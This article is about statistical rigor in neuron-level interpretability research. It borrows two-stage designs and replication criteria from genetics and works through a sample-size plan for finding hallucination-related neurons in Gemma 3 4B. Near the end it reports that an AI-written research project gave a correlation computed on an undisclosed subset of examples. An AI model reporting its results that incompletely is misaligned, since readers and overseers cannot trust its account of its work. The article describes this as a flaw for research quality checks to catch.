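Many genome-wide studies had two stages because measuring variants was expensive. Researchers measured every variant in some of the people, then measured only the promising variants in the rest. *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs* (Stanhope and Skol, 2012) compared the costs of such designs. The best designs cost up to 80% less than measuring every variant in everyone, with 78% power instead of 80%.

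In a neuron screen, measuring 50 neurons on a new prompt takes about as much compute as measuring all 348,160, because one forward pass computes every neuron's activation. The researcher also has to label the prompt either way.

Splitting the prompts also reduces power. In the million-unit example with 4,000 prompts, a single Bonferroni-corrected screen using all the prompts finds about 809 of the 1,000 true units. If the researcher instead selects units at p below 0.001 on half the prompts, then tests the roughly 1,880 candidates on the other half with a Bonferroni correction, only about 535 true units pass both stages.

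Geneticists recover most of this loss with a joint analysis, which combines evidence from both stages in the final test. Stanhope and Skol note that this is substantially more powerful than testing the second sample alone. But joint analysis also brings back part of the winner's curse.

Held-out prompts give unbiased estimates and, if they come from a different source, also test whether the finding generalises. In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group on replication in genetics preferred independent datasets for the second sample and warned against splitting one well-powered study into two less conclusive ones.

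A failure to replicate on data from a new source is harder to interpret, though, because the original finding may have been false or may hold only for the original source. In *Chapter 11*, a textbook account of genome-wide studies, Bush and Moore (2012) recommend confirming an association in the original population before testing it in others. A neuron screen can do both at once by testing on new questions from the original dataset and, separately, on questions from another dataset.

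### A worked plan

Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons in Gemma 3 4B whose correlation with hallucination is at least 0.10, and will follow up at most 50 of them. A run means generating and judging one answer. Half the answers in the first three stages of the plan are hallucinated.

| Stage | Questions | Runs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, on trivia questions | 4,000 | 4,000 | p below 1.4 in 10 million |
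| Confirmation, on new questions from the same dataset | 2,100 | 2,100 | p below 0.001, same direction |
| Confirmation, on a different dataset | 2,100 | 2,100 | p below 0.001, same direction |
| Ablation of all the candidates together | 200 | 4,200 | A larger effect than any of 20 control groups |
| Ablation of each candidate | 430 | 86,000 | p below 0.001 against matched controls |

The confirmation threshold of 0.001 is 0.05 divided by 50, the maximum number of neurons tested at this stage. It can be this lenient because the researcher is no longer searching all the neurons. If more than 50 pass the discovery stage, the researcher should use a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the highest scores, to select which ones continue.

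At that threshold, about 1,710 questions would give 80% power in one dataset. But with 80% power in each of two datasets, a neuron has only a 64% chance of passing both. With 2,100 questions in each, power rises to about 90% and the chance of passing both to about 81%. A neuron with a true correlation of 0.10 in both datasets has about a 70% chance of being confirmed when the discovery stage is included. These sample sizes are based on the minimum correlation of interest, not the inflated estimates from discovery.

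Liu, Papasian and colleagues (2008), in *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?*, show why a confirmation sample must be large. In their example, 20 variants each explain 1% of a trait's variance. A study of 4,000 people has about a 10% chance of detecting any given variant, but an 88% chance of detecting at least one. A second study of the same size has only a 49% chance of confirming a variant the first study detected, even at a much more lenient significance threshold of 1 in 10,000. Raising that chance to 80% takes at least 6,000 people.

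Liu and colleagues also question how much replication proves, calculating that an association replicated in three of four follow-up studies has only a 31% chance of being true. But their figures imply a significance threshold of 0.05 even in the first genome-wide search. Under their assumptions of 20 true variants among 500,000 and 90% power, a hit at a threshold of 5 in 100 million would have a better than 99% chance of being true even before replication.

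Interventions account for about 92% of the runs in the plan. For each candidate, the researcher ablates the neuron and three matched controls on 430 questions, which takes 1,720 runs. With 430 questions, the test has 80% power to detect an average difference between the candidate and its controls of 0.2 standard deviations of that difference. Each ablation can change the answer, so a person or another model must judge every answer again. Ablating all 348,160 neurons one at a time would take over 300 million runs, even without controls.

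The group ablation comes first because it takes little compute and can reveal neurons that compensate for each other. If the group has no more effect than the control groups, the researcher may decide to use fewer runs for the individual tests, although neurons with opposite effects could have cancelled out. Limiting the individual tests to ten candidates would reduce the runs from 86,000 to about 13,300, partly because the Bonferroni correction becomes less strict. The researcher could choose the ten by their confirmed correlations or, if the output is a single number such as a log-probability, by their gradients. Either way, the researcher should not use the ablation questions to choose them.

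### Choices that multiply the tests

The plan allows for one way of scoring the neurons, but researchers often try several. If they try every combination of three ways of averaging over tokens, three scores, four sets of prompts and two ways of treating refusals, they run 72 analyses, and the correction for multiple comparisons has to cover all of them.

Researchers who have tried many analyses can report and correct for all of them without needing a much larger sample. The number of tests rises from 348,160 to about 25 million, which raises the required z-score from 5.26 to 6.00. Detecting a correlation of 0.10 with 80% power then takes about 4,680 prompts instead of 3,720, an increase of only about 26%.

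Automated research makes this accounting more important. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes explanations of model behavior, runs experiments and checks the results. If a result fails the checks, the system revises the hypothesis or experiment and tries again, until a result passes or the revision budget runs out. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% false positive rate, would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The system's checks include repeating supported findings with other methods, datasets or models, which should lower the false positive rate. The system also saves its revision history, so users could report the number of attempts.

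Writing down the analysis beforehand avoids much of the problem. The 2007 working group allowed geneticists to use a more lenient threshold for variants that seemed more likely to matter, but only if they declared it before starting the analysis. For neurons, the equivalent would be a more lenient threshold for certain layers.

### When reasonable choices give different answers

Correcting for all 72 analyses limits false hits, but it doesn't show whether the conclusion depends on which analysis is used. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured this dependence for circuits in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale registered the plan in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome.

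The study varied seven choices, including how to rank the connections between components, how to ablate them, how to measure performance and how to decide the circuit's size. Every option came from published code. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one ranking method crashed, which left 15,840. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit because no size met the chosen performance rule. A fixed program turned each of the 7,561 resulting circuits into a short claim about its main layers and number of components.

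Two combinations chosen at random led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of the circuits, was that many components were involved, mainly in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that a few components in late layers were responsible. Using the same performance measure throughout lowered the disagreement rate to 59.4%. Standardising any other single choice lowered it by at most about 3 percentage points.

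Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits with the same number of connections, the claims differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections led to the same claim, but at each of the eight smaller sizes, the claims differed in between 34% and 58% of pairs. This is a serious problem for the method because small circuits are the easiest for people to interpret.

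Mahale also checked whether the circuits were different routes to the same behavior. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate their accuracies would produce by chance, so they were not interchangeable. The results cover circuits in one model on one task, so the 73% can't be applied to lists of neurons.

A similar check of a neuron screen would take little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that researchers can reuse saved activations to measure how much a result varies. Saving one two-byte number per neuron for 10,000 prompts in Gemma 3 4B takes about 7 gigabytes. The researcher could run all 72 analyses on these activations and report how many select each named neuron. A neuron that 65 analyses select is a much safer choice than one that only 4 select.

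### How often researchers report uncertainty

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that checks interpretability research by reading the report and running the code. They applied it to 10 published projects by human researchers and 20 projects by AI agents. Half of the agents' projects were attempts to replicate known results, and the other half were open-ended investigations.

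One checklist item required error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests for the key results, with an explanation of what variation these measured. Of the 30 projects, 24 (80%) failed this item. It was the most common failure on the checklist when Bai and colleagues took the majority verdict of three runs of the checker.

The 80% failure rate is not an estimate for published research, because it includes 20 projects by AI agents, all of which failed. The 10 human projects, 6 of which passed, were not a random sample of the field. Projects failed for not properly reporting uncertainty, not for lacking a statistically significant result.

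Only 2 of the 30 projects failed a separate requirement that effects be clearly larger than trivial. Most of the projects therefore reported effects that looked substantial without showing how much those effects might vary.

Running the code exposed problems that a reader of the report could have missed. In one AI-written project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it was computed on only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. The undisclosed subset made this result look worse, but it could just as easily have made it look better.

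### What to report

Most of the 2007 working group's criteria for genetics carry over to neurons. A confirmation should use the same definition of hallucination, the same neuron and, at first, the same score as the discovery stage, and it should find a correlation of the same sign and similar size. The group also wanted a combined analysis to give a smaller p-value than the first study alone, and suggested checking notable variants with a second measurement technology. A neuron screen could do the equivalent by having a second judge relabel some of the answers.

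In a separately trained model, the researcher has to repeat the whole screen instead. The working group also asked for a summary of all known attempts to replicate a finding, including failed ones.

A report on one neuron from the worked plan could fit in a short table. The results here are invented:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Units tested | 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, with one analysis fixed in advance and no others tried |
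| Independent observations | 4,000 trivia questions, one answer each, with no shared templates |
| Correction | Bonferroni at 5%, so p below 1.4 in 10 million |
| Discovery effect | Correlation of 0.13 |
| Confirmation effects | 0.10 on new trivia questions (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.14); 0.05 on biomedical questions (0.01 to 0.09) |
| Controls | Labels shuffled within topics; three matched neurons for the ablation |
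| Intervention effect | Ablation lowered the hallucination rate by 0.4 percentage points more than the controls did (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 1.8) |
| Claim | The neuron's activity weakly predicts hallucinated answers to trivia questions |

The claim is limited to trivia because the biomedical result has a p-value of about 0.02, above the 0.001 threshold. It is limited to prediction because the confidence interval for the intervention's effect includes zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which other explanations remain possible.

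One objection is that these rules would burden exploratory work. Researchers often find interesting neurons by looking at examples, changing the prompts and following up on surprises, and they can't register a plan for something they haven't thought of yet. Collecting thousands of labelled answers before mentioning an odd neuron would slow this work for little benefit.

But exploratory work only needs to be labelled as such. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts hypothesis-generating work from its framework. The 2007 working group likewise accepted first reports without replication, provided they were clearly presented as preliminary, and saw value in releasing the full results early. But it said that expensive follow-up work should not go far until other data had conclusively confirmed the association.
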